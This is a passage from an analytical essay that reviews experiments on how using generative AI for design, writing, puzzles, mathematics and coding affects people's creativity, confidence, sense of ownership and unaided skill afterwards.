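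The fall is also uncertain. The interval almost reaches zero, and the AI group happened to start with the higher average, so some of its fall may be regression to the mean. By the end, the groups were only 0.17 points apart, which could easily be chance.

The results for design performance are even less certain. The interval runs from a loss of 0.5 standard deviations to a gain of 1.6 standard deviations, partly because the eight judges barely agreed (their agreement score was 0.16 for the first sketches and 0.21 for the revised ones). The judges scored clarity, detail and visual communication, so the experiment doesn't show whether the buildings became more original.

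Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. The students rated it on six items, and the results differed between items in ways the average doesn't show. Compared with the ArchDaily group, students with AI found the work less physically demanding but perhaps more frustrating (+0.76, interval −0.01 to 1.52). They typed 110 words on average, and one told the generator that its picture "also has grass on the roof, you failed". The ArchDaily group typed an average of nine words of search terms.

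### Higher standards, blurred authorship or lost confidence

A student who has just watched a generator finish a building design in seconds may judge their own imagination by a higher standard, and so rate themselves lower even though they have as many good ideas as before. Seven experiments with 6,801 people, reported by PsyPost, provide some evidence against this explanation. Participants saw creative work that the researchers had randomly labelled as made by AI or by a person. They felt more creative after seeing work labelled as AI-made, which suggests that they saw AI as easy competition. But they only looked at the work and didn't have to make anything of their own alongside it.

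Students may also be unsure which ideas are theirs. If ChatGPT proposed a courtyard and the student moved it to the south side, it isn't obvious whose idea it was. This uncertainty should affect ratings of statements about the task, such as "My responses to the task were creative", more than ratings of statements about the student's imagination. In the architecture experiment, the relative declines were about equal for both kinds of statement, so the results don't favour this explanation over the others.

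Or students may really have lost confidence. Someone who asks five times for a flat roof and gets grass each time may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they are bad at developing ideas.

The clearest evidence for blurred authorship comes from *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology of 35 students of user-experience design. As homework, each student developed three concepts for shared spaces without AI and then three with ChatGPT 3.5. They rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident I came up with creative ideas to solve my design challenge" from 1 to 5. The median was 4 after the concepts made without AI and 3 after those made with ChatGPT. Students also reported less flow, creative stimulation and energy with ChatGPT.

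Two experienced designers rated all the concepts without knowing which involved ChatGPT and saw no difference in creativity, so worse concepts don't explain the lower confidence. The wording of the statement might explain it, because a student who pastes in ChatGPT's concept and then hesitates to say "I came up with" it is answering accurately. About half the students described less ownership or pride, and one compared the experience to developing a teammate's idea.

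However, every student used ChatGPT second. By then they had used their three best ideas for the same brief, and they may have been tired of it. Even without AI, they would probably have had low energy and low confidence when working on a fourth, fifth and sixth concept. Fu and colleagues varied the order and found no change in self-efficacy, which makes the order a more plausible explanation, though their sessions were also much shorter.

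To distinguish between these readings, researchers could ask people after an AI session how well they expect to do on the next task without AI, and then give them that task. If their expectations fell but their scores didn't, they would have lost confidence without losing ability.

### What design students say about themselves

*A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano in September and October 2025 and reports on the 223 who answered in English. The survey asked directly about creativity and ownership.

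| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| They feel less creative since they began using AI | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Their projects feel less their own since they began using AI | 31% | 25% | 44% |

Broadbent concludes that frequent use of AI "does not affect the perception of project ownership or creativity". That is too strong when almost a third of the students say it does. The survey isn't evidence of a decline in ability either, because "less creative" could mean that a student has fewer ideas when working alone, or only that they now do less of the creative work themselves.

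The students' habits may explain why most didn't report a loss. About 68% used AI for brainstorming, but only 32% used it to generate images or drawings, and only 12% used it for rapid prototyping. About 86% said they edited its output most of the time or always. Broadbent suggests that students deliberately keep certain stages for themselves. They may also have found the tools less useful for those stages, and the survey results fit both explanations.

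How people use AI seems to affect their sense of ownership. Penn State describes an experiment in which professionals were assigned to write without AI, collaborate actively with it, or copy and paste its answers. According to HR Dive, copying reduced feelings of ownership by 20%, and self-efficacy and meaning by 10%, compared with writing unaided. People who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result. Someone who enjoys working with AI may therefore still feel less capable afterwards. Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, likewise found that using AI reduced ownership and perceived meaning among 408 people.

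### Authenticity and the effort behind a piece

Carson and colleagues, at the University of Essex, asked people how authentic they felt while making a piece, meaning how much they felt like themselves. Their second study repeated the recall task with 250 people in Britain. Authenticity ratings averaged 6.2 out of 7 for solo work and 5.0 for AI-assisted work. People also rated their AI-assisted work as less creative than their solo work (4.5 compared with 5.4). Guilt, shame and disgust were slightly higher with AI, but the averages stayed below 2 out of 7.

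After Carson and colleagues accounted for how much effort people said each work had taken, the gap in authenticity remained but the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared. The lower motivation may therefore have more to do with how easy the projects were than with AI.

Participants were not assigned to use AI, although the paper calls its studies experiments. They chose which works to recall, and the solo and AI-assisted works differed in kind. Crafts, hobbies and do-it-yourself projects made up 59 of the solo works and 25 of the AI-assisted ones.

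Carson and colleagues propose that AI-assisted work feels less authentic to its makers because they feel it contains less of their love. In the second study, differences in perceived love statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. They tried to test this explanation in a third study by prompting people to think about either the passionate or the routine side of their solo work. The prompts didn't significantly change how much love people saw in that work, so whether love affects authenticity remains untested.

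### From lower confidence to lower ability

These feelings matter for creative ability if they change what people do. Krajcer and colleagues suggest that designers could get into a cycle of relying on ChatGPT, losing confidence and then relying on it more. If using AI makes people less confident or makes their work feel less meaningful, they might practise less, and their unaided ability might then decline.

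Researchers have tested the first link most often, with mixed results. There is much less evidence for the next link, from confidence or meaning to practice. Krajcer and colleagues cite research in which creative confidence predicts creative achievement, but success also builds confidence, so the prediction doesn't show which came first.

The closest test is in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), which asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half were told that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI software had. Participants could then add a slogan of their own. Those told that AI wrote the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful (by 0.07 standard deviations). They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely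 to offer a slogan, a fall of about 13% relative to the 26% who did so overall.

The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *When people think AI did the creative work*, says the effects were similar in both countries, but the paper says the fall in effort came mainly from the Dutch sample. Nobody in the experiment worked with AI. The label lowered both meaning and effort, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. People may have skipped the slogan because they assumed the software could easily write many more. An AI label doesn't always reduce effort. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson found that it lowered people's opinion of a short story but not the time they spent reading it or their willingness to work to finish it.

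Leaving out one optional slogan is also very different from giving up practice. None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they practised less over months, or whether their unaided work got worse as a result. One student in Delft said that everything they had written since the previous November had been "touched by AI", but a single interview can't show how this affected the student's writing.

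Even if lower confidence reduces practice and less practice reduces skill, the total effect may be small. For example, using invented numbers, if AI lowered a designer's confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of confidence changed practice by 0.3, and each standard deviation of practice changed skill by 0.4, the loss of skill would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 standard deviations. The loss could grow if lower skill then reduced confidence further. But lower confidence might not reduce practice at all, because people who miss the feeling of ownership may go back to working by hand. In the Milan survey, 53% said that wanting to do the work themselves discouraged them a lot or a great deal from using AI.

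AI can also reduce practice without affecting confidence. The Delft students sketched and made collages less when they had ChatGPT, whatever they felt about their ideas. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people can feel strong ownership of things they could never have made alone, such as an illustrated graphic novel. A questionnaire about confidence wouldn't reveal if a theatre designer who is proud of every generated poster had stopped drawing a year ago.

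## Creativity tests after the AI is taken away

Two studies gave some people a chatbot for creative tasks and then tested everyone without it. Kumar and colleagues tested people about a minute after their last round with AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested students the next day and again about a month later. Researchers and journalists often cite both as evidence that AI makes people less creative.

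A creativity test taken after the AI is removed can show harm: people who used AI do worse than a control group that worked alone throughout. It can show no lasting gain if both groups do equally well. It can also show that former AI users are individually as original as the controls but have ideas that are more alike. A theatre designer would probably notice the harm eventually, but would have to compare posters by several designers to notice the extra similarity.

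### Unusual uses after a list of ideas or strategies

In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. They had two minutes for each of three objects, and later two minutes for a new object without AI. For the first three objects, a third of them saw seven uses suggested by the language model GPT-4o. Another third saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as combining the object with something else or changing its size. The strategies stood in for a chatbot that coaches people instead of giving answers. The control group saw neither.

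A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of all 9,457 ideas from 1 to 5. Neither kind of help significantly raised originality, even while people could see it. GPT-4o's suggestions averaged 3.25, about half a point more than the ideas submitted by the people who saw them. These people submitted about five ideas per object, so they weren't copying all seven suggestions.

On the final object, people who had seen strategies were less original than the controls (p = 0.009). Those who had seen ideas didn't differ significantly from the controls (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). All three groups listed about the same number of uses.

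The paper shows the average scores only in a chart, but its test statistic, H = 9.14, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For this test, the share of variation in ranked originality that goes with group membership is about

$$\frac{H}{n-1}=\frac{9.14}{459}\approx 0.02$$

The kind of help people had received accounted for about 2% of the differences between them, or less if the test counted each idea separately.

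People shown the strategies also wrote lists with less variety among the items than the controls did, both while the strategies were on the screen and afterwards (p = 0.017 in the final round). People shown GPT-4o's ideas wrote lists about as varied as the controls'.

To measure collective diversity, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly drew seven ideas at random from each group and calculated how different they were. In the final round, ideas from the strategies group were more alike. The researchers call this persistent homogenization, but the three groups had been about equally varied in the earlier rounds, so they had measured no earlier loss of collective diversity that could persist. They also don't report the size of the final gap or a significance test for it in the text. There is stronger evidence that each person's own list became less varied.

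### Word puzzles after answers or hints

In the second experiment, 640 other people did puzzles from the Remote Associates Test, in which the solver has to find one word that goes with three others. Participants had a minute for each of three puzzles, then attempted two more without AI. During the first three, some people saw GPT-4o's answer. Others saw words associated with each clue and were encouraged to find the link themselves, while the control group had no help.

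People who saw answers did best while the answers were available. On the two final puzzles, the group that had received hints had a solve rate 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6), or about one fewer correct answer for every five people.

The group that had seen answers didn't differ significantly from the controls (p = 0.68), but this doesn't rule out harm from seeing answers. The paper's p-values and the interval above imply that this group solved about 3 points fewer than the controls, and the data are compatible with a difference between 11 points fewer and 5 points more.

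The intervals are probably also a little too narrow. The paper's degrees of freedom imply 1,260 observations, so the analysis treated each person's two final answers as independent. If the two answers correlated at 0.3, for example, the standard error should be √1.3 times as large, and the interval for the hints group would run from about 1.5 to 19.7 points. The loss would still be statistically significant, but less clearly.

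The table compares each group with the controls in the final round.

| Unaided result | After ideas or answers | After strategies or hints |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of uses | No significant difference | Lower |
| Number of uses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Variety within a person's list | No significant difference | Lower |
| Puzzles solved | About 3 points fewer, not significant | 10.6 points fewer |

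Coaching therefore harmed performance on both tests, relative to working alone. Direct answers produced no lasting gain and no clear harm. In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues warn more generally that AI assistance "may inadvertently hinder independent creative performance", a warning that fits the coaching results much better than the others.

Nobody took an unaided test at the start, so the experiments can't show whether the coached people got worse or only missed an improvement from practising alone. They missed just six minutes of unaided practice at thinking of uses, or three minutes at solving puzzles.

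### Why coaching did worse than giving answers

Many people would expect the opposite, because someone who gets a hint still has to think. Kumar and colleagues expected coaching to take more effort at first and perhaps help later.

Coached people may have stopped trying on the puzzles, where they could move on as soon as they had submitted an answer. Some people stopped trying after losing AI help with arithmetic and reading in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Reduced effort is a less plausible explanation for the uses test, because Kumar and colleagues' coached participants listed as many uses as everyone else and so evidently hadn't given up.

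The people who had received hints did worst and found the final puzzles hardest, possibly because they were tired. The hints were much longer than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that reading them may have worn people out. Losing help could also make an ordinary task feel harder by contrast, but this explanation fits the results less well. If it were right, the people who had seen the answers should have struggled most, because the assisted puzzles had been easiest for them.

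In the uses test, people may also have kept applying the strategies they had seen. GPT-4o's uses for a tyre are little help with a bottle, but a strategy such as "combine it with something else" works for any object, and someone who keeps using it might propose a bottle lamp, a table lamp and a shoe lamp. The coached group's final ideas tended to be more similar to their own earlier ideas than the control group's were to theirs, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

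On this reading, people learned strategies from the AI and then relied on them too much. That would be a form of fixation, and a reminder to ignore the strategies might remove it. A loss of the ability to think of uses would be harder to reverse. The experiment included no such reminder, so it can't distinguish fixation from a loss of ability.

Lower confidence could have contributed to the hints group's poor performance on the final puzzles. Participants' estimates of their own creativity fell by more than twice as much in the hints group as in the control group. But they gave their second estimate after the final puzzles, so doing badly may have lowered their confidence instead.

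The "coach" in these experiments was also a poor one, because it showed everyone a block of text five seconds into each task, had no access to what they had written and couldn't answer questions. The results are a good reason not to assume that hints protect people's abilities, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot that discusses a person's own ideas.

### Seven days in the laboratory

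Liu and colleagues followed 61 university students in China for a week. On the first day, everyone worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the other 30 continued without AI. On the seventh day, everyone again worked without AI.

Students did two tasks each day. They had three minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a pen or a brick, and unlimited time for a product problem, such as devising new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Two raters for each task scored the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and their scores agreed closely. For the unusual uses, Liu and colleagues added up the scores of each student's ideas, so students who listed more ideas tended to get higher totals.

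In each cell of the table, the ChatGPT group's average comes first and the control group's second.

| Measure | Day 1, no AI | Day 6, ChatGPT or no AI | Day 7, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of uses (total) | 8.8 / 7.5 | 39.8 / 14.8 | 17.6 / 13.0 |
| Usefulness of uses (total) | 34.4 / 29.9 | 51.9 / 28.7 | 26.7 / 27.3 |
| Kinds of use | 6.8 / 5.9 | 8.7 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 5.8 |
| Creativity of product solution | 4.35 / 3.97 | 3.76 / 2.95 | 3.90 / 3.38 |

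Only comparisons between the groups on the same day are very informative, because the scores depend heavily on the task. The controls' average novelty total fell from 30.8 on Day 2 to 14.8 on Day 6, even though they had no AI on either day.

On Day 6, students using ChatGPT had a novelty total more than two and a half times that of the controls. A day later, without ChatGPT, they had lost most of this advantage, but they did not score significantly below the controls on any measure. Their novelty total was still higher by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.053). Their product solutions also scored significantly higher for usefulness (p = 0.021), though the paper's text reports that no measure differed. With about ten measures, one significant result could easily occur by chance.

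ChatGPT also didn't damage the students' ability to recognise their own best idea. After listing uses, each student picked the one they considered most creative, and Liu and colleagues compared its score with that of the student's highest-rated idea. The two groups did about equally well on Day 7.

For novelty, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a gain of one standard deviation, so harm is unlikely. For usefulness, the groups' averages were almost equal, but the interval includes a loss of just over half a standard deviation, so harm is harder to rule out. With 61 people, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

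About a month later, the students listed uses for a sponge without AI. Former ChatGPT users had an average novelty score of 2.56, compared with 2.40 for controls, which was not a significant difference according to the paper's text. A separate table in the paper shows a significant difference in favour of the former users (p = 0.038). The results probably differ because the first averages the ideas' scores and the second adds them up. Former users named more kinds of use (5.4 compared with 4.3), so they probably listed more ideas, which would raise their total.

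Liu and colleagues' results therefore show no lasting gain in creative performance, or perhaps a small one, and no sign of a general decline. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that AI "boxes human creative capability in the long run". Pulse Nigeria's *Study Shows Using AI Could Be Risky For Your Brain* (2026) went further, saying that frequent use of ChatGPT may reduce creativity over time. According to the blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a viral message cited the same 61 students as proof of a permanent loss of originality.

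### Ideas that stayed more alike

Liu and colleagues measured how similar the students' unusual uses were, by cosine similarity and by counting the strings of characters that two answers shared. The worrying result is that the ChatGPT group again ranked highest, this time for similarity.

| Period | Cosine similarity | Shared strings |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 0.35 / 0.36 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Average of Days 2 to 6 | 0.51 / 0.37 | 7.6 / 3.2 |
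| Day 7, no AI | 0.36 / 0.33 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Day 30, no AI | 0.39 / 0.33 | 2.3 / 1.5 |

Students who used ChatGPT were about as original as the controls, but their ideas were more alike. The gap in cosine similarity between the two groups was about 0.13 while students had ChatGPT, 0.03 the day after and 0.06 a month later. Liu and colleagues report the last gap as highly significant (p ≤ 0.001).

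The gap was larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because any remaining influence from ChatGPT's ideas would be expected to fade. The pattern is stranger still on a third measure, how widely each group's ideas spread over a map of meanings. The groups did not differ on Day 7 (an area of 0.22 for both), but they differed clearly on Day 30 (0.15 for former ChatGPT users and 0.23 for controls).

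Perhaps sponges happened to bring out a difference that the Day 7 object didn't. The students may also have kept using ChatGPT after the laboratory sessions ended. Liu and colleagues don't report how much either group used it during those weeks, and the group that had just spent five days with it may have used it more.

The gap could also be due to chance, and the small p-value is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Thirty students form 435 pairs, and one student with very typical ideas makes 29 of those pairs more similar. Treating every pair as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is, a problem Jo and Raghavan found in other studies of similarity. It would be safer to shuffle the students between the two groups many times and count how often a gap of 0.06 appeared by chance.

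Even if the gap is real, it could reflect wording rather than ideas. Students who had read ChatGPT's answers for five days may have started to write fuller, more uniform phrases. Longer answers share more strings, and their embeddings tend to be closer together, even when the ideas differ. The phrases "use it as a decorative planter for small herbs" and "herb pot" express the same idea at different lengths. People could sort all the sponge uses into kinds, as Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did with avatar sketches, to show whether the former users were thinking of the same things.

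If they were, anchoring is a plausible reason. ChatGPT wouldn't have shown them uses for this sponge, but it may have left them favouring categories, such as art projects and gardening, that fit almost any object. Reduced effort doesn't explain the result well, because former users named at least as many kinds of use as the controls.

### Later tests of the same questions

*The word permanent isn't in the paper* also reports that the journal *Technology in Society* published an extended version of Liu and colleagues' study in 2025. The extended version describes the same experiment with the same students, so it doesn't count as a replication.

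A larger experiment also found no lasting gain. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) had 196 university students improve a product and then invent a new one without AI. For the first task, one group worked alone and another used ChatGPT however they liked. The ChatGPT group's improvements were more creative, but their later inventions were about as creative as those of the group that had worked alone. When using ChatGPT, students had most often told it to produce the solutions.

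Another group had to come up with its own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. These students gained nothing on the first task but did better than both other groups on the second. Neither of the earlier studies found that people who had used AI were more creative without it than people who had worked alone.

The order of the work may explain these results. Kumar and colleagues' coached participants had only five seconds to think before the strategies appeared, whereas Wong and Qiu's students already had their own ideas for ChatGPT to respond to. *Borrowed or kept?* reports a similar contrast in reasoning after a writing task. People who had to settle on their own position before consulting AI did no worse than those who never used it.

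Wong and Qiu's instructions delayed students' use of the chatbot, but they also took students through generating, improving and evaluating ideas, which could have helped on the second task even without AI. None of the three groups followed the same steps without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how much ChatGPT itself contributed. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) concludes from this and related studies that the effect on people may depend on when and how they use AI in a task.

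The similarity finding has less support. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people who used AI produced more similar work. The average effect in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), is about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the 0.86 that Holzner and colleagues estimated from four studies.

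That average is mostly about work made with AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer analysed the few studies that gave people new tasks afterwards, and found signs that the similarity continued. They call this evidence "preliminary", as quoted in Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). They compare the effect to fixation on examples and stress that their findings do not show that AI reduces creativity.

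Researchers who fear a gradual loss of creative ability have not yet shown that it occurs. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) explain how creative "atrophy" might work and how to measure it, but they still treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### From word tasks to design work

Participants in all these experiments worked only in words, and none drew anything, arranged a page or turned an idea into a finished piece. The product problems used by Liu and colleagues and by Wong and Qiu are closest to design because, like a design brief, they require new ideas that suit a purpose, but they cover only ideation.

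Listing uses for a bottle may also be the wrong task for detecting whether designers' ideas are alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI made ideas more alike when people solved a defined problem than when they did open-ended tests of divergent thinking. If the same is true after the AI is gone, designers' ideas for a shared brief might stay more alike than those of Liu and colleagues' students did. No study has yet tested this with design briefs.

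The participants also had less at stake than most designers. Kumar and colleagues paid people $1.57 for about 12 minutes of listing uses for objects, or $1.30 for about 10 minutes of puzzles. Someone doing several such studies in an evening has little reason to struggle with a hard puzzle. A freelancer whose next commission depends on a poster would probably keep trying after losing the generator, so harm from reduced effort might not appear in paid work. Students are still learning, and may pick up a chatbot's habits more readily than experienced designers.

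The largest difference is the length of use. Kumar and colleagues' participants saw AI suggestions for at most six minutes, and Liu and colleagues' students used ChatGPT for five days, but only for two tasks a day. Neither period is long enough for a practised skill to fade. Kumar and colleagues think longer use would probably have stronger effects, which is reasonable if the cause is lost practice. But if the cause was that long hints tired people, or that people hadn't yet learned when to drop a strategy, the effect could shrink as they got used to the tool.

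People in the uses experiment also barely relied on the AI. They wrote mostly ordinary ideas while the AI's list showed better ones, so removing the list changed little. A designer who accepts a generator's second image delegates much more of the work. The models used were from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones can produce a complete design and revise it on request, so people can delegate more but also have more finished examples to learn from.

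Wong and Qiu's experiment offers the theatre designer the most practical suggestion, which is to sketch a few ideas for *Macbeth* before opening the generator. Trying this would take little effort, but the students who worked this way produced less creative solutions with ChatGPT than those who used it freely, so a designer with a poster due tomorrow may have good reason to skip the sketching.

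## Practising with AI: when skill grows and when it falls

People who have just used AI for creative tasks usually do about as well without it as people who never had it. But a short creativity test is a poor measure of a skill that takes practice. Experiments on writing, mathematics, coding and puzzles are more revealing, because people can improve noticeably at these within an hour. People learned more with AI in some of these experiments and less in others.

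### Practice and examples

Designers build skill by doing the work themselves and by studying examples. A simple learning-by-doing equation combines the two. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data:

$$S_{t+1}=(1-\delta)S_t+a\,p_t+b\,e_t$$

Here S is unaided skill, t is the year, and δ is the share of skill that fades in a year. The designer's own practice is p, and the examples they study are e. The numbers a and b are the skill gained from each unit of p and e, respectively.

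Cognitive offloading reduces learning from practice (p), so people may learn less about the tasks they hand over. However, a generator can increase learning from examples (e), because it produces examples tailored to the task. A designer ends up more skilled with AI than without it only if the extra learning from examples is larger than the learning lost from practice.

In the table, three designers each start with a skill of 50 and lose 10% of it in a year. A generator adds 15 points to the score of any poster made with it.

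| | Works by hand | Delegates to AI | Uses AI and studies its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill kept from last year | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Learned from own practice | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Learned from examples | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unaided skill a year later | 52 | 48 | 53 |
| Score of a typical poster | 52 | 63 | 68 |

Both designers who use AI now make much better posters than they did a year ago, but one has become less skilled and the other more. The theatre couldn't tell which was which from the improvement in their posters.

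If their habits never change, each designer's skill approaches the level at which yearly learning equals yearly forgetting, (ap + be)/δ. That level is 70 for the designer who works by hand, 30 for the one who delegates and 80 for the one who studies. By the fifth year, the designer who works by hand makes posters that score 58 without AI, while the one who delegates makes posters that score 57 with it. But if the generator improved enough to add two more points every year, the delegating designer's posters would never get worse, and nobody would notice the decline in skill.

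### Cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of people learning more with AI. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear professional writing and then randomly divided them into three groups. One group practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that revised the text instantly, another rewrote it alone, and the third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most did so again the next day.

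The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the first test and 0.41 a day later. They had also worked less hard, making about a quarter as many keystrokes.

The equation suggests that this happened because the AI users gave up about four minutes of practice that taught almost nothing, and saw a good example instead. A day later, people who had practised alone were only 0.05 standard deviations ahead of people who hadn't practised at all, a difference that could easily be chance.

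A further experiment with 2,003 people supports this explanation. Some of them only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten and couldn't edit it. On the later test, they did as well as people who had practised with the tool and 0.37 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone.

The size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. Human readers, who chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, saw a smaller difference. They picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time. In another experiment, GPT-4o scored letters from people who had practised with AI higher than letters from people who had received feedback from professional editors, but human readers had no preference between the two groups' letters.

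Cover letters are also unusually easy to learn from examples. Lira and colleagues note that a single example shows the short sentences and bold headings, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how to reach it. Posters are somewhere in between. A designer can see from a finished poster that a large title works well against an empty background, but not how to draw a convincing hand.

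In some fields, people may keep learning from AI's examples for years. Lira and colleagues cite research on the board game Go, where human players' moves became better and more novel after AI surpassed the best humans. Those players still had to choose every move themselves during matches, so they kept practising.

### Essays on an unfamiliar subject

People can learn more from a longer task, but they can also delegate more of it to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without AI.

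Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the controls, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, which is only weak evidence of a lasting gain (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on that test, though nobody broke them in the second session. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the first gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

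The researchers read the chat logs and sorted the users by whether they had used ChatGPT as a tutor, had it do the work, or done both. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and students who had no AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First essay, AI allowed | Essay a week later | Test the same day | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
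| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| To do the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who delegated the work to ChatGPT submitted by far the best first essays but had no advantage a week later. Their first essays were mostly AI text, so the fall in quality mainly reflects the loss of that text. The result fits the idea that delegation improves the work without improving the person's skill, but the last row describes only about six students, and their later scores are too imprecise to show whether they had learned less than students without AI.

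Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model of effort. When students use AI as a tutor, they learn more from each minute of reading. When AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so a student who cares mainly about the essay has little reason to read or write. A designer working to a client's deadline is in much the same position.

Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the task, so the experiment can't show what happens when people use AI to finish early, as many of Chen and colleagues' illustrators did. The students also knew they would be tested that day and could win money for correct answers. Lira and colleagues' participants had similar incentives, whereas designers are usually paid for finished posters rather than for what they learn while making them.

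### Fractions and reading passages

The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* offered no reward for learning. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could supply every answer. The AI was then removed without warning for three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%.

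The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could pass this test by asking for answers. This test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only six of the 191 people with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before they had AI. The gap shrank to six points (71% compared with 77%, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment used reading passages with 201 people. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the controls.

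The next table divides the second experiment's participants by how they said they had used AI.

| Use of AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

These results don't show that asking for answers did the damage or that hints were harmless, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who had AI and ignored it scored 12 points higher than the controls, although neither group had any help. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined, and people who asked for hints may have been too. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

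Some of the drop may also come from reduced effort rather than lost skill. The researchers suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people feel that unaided work takes too long. Participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and nobody tested them later. Skipping a problem out of boredom doesn't change S in the equation, but someone who keeps skipping problems will practise less and eventually lose skill.

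### An unfamiliar programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which professional software developers learned less with AI. The trial came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The 52 developers knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half of them had a GPT-4o assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

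Anthropic's summary of the trial reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. News reports usually give this as "17% lower", but in relative terms the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the controls. The paper itself gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

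In return, the developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the developers learned from fixing these errors, which would make this work, though frustrating, the most valuable practice in the task.

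The researchers identified six ways of using AI in the screen recordings. In three of them, developers asked for explanations or only about concepts. The 12 people who did this averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the controls. Another 12 left the coding or the error-fixing to the assistant and averaged about 33%. Two developers had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood it. They averaged 86%, but a result from two people is far too little evidence to recommend their method.

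### Logic puzzles with a price on help

Participants in these studies chose how much to rely on AI, so careful people may have used it more carefully. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, influenced that choice by deducting points for help. They gave 124 people puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. For the middle 20 minutes of the experiment, two groups could give up a small part of their score to see where one object belonged. The deduction was randomly set low or high, and a third group had no help. Everyone also solved puzzles without help before and after this period.

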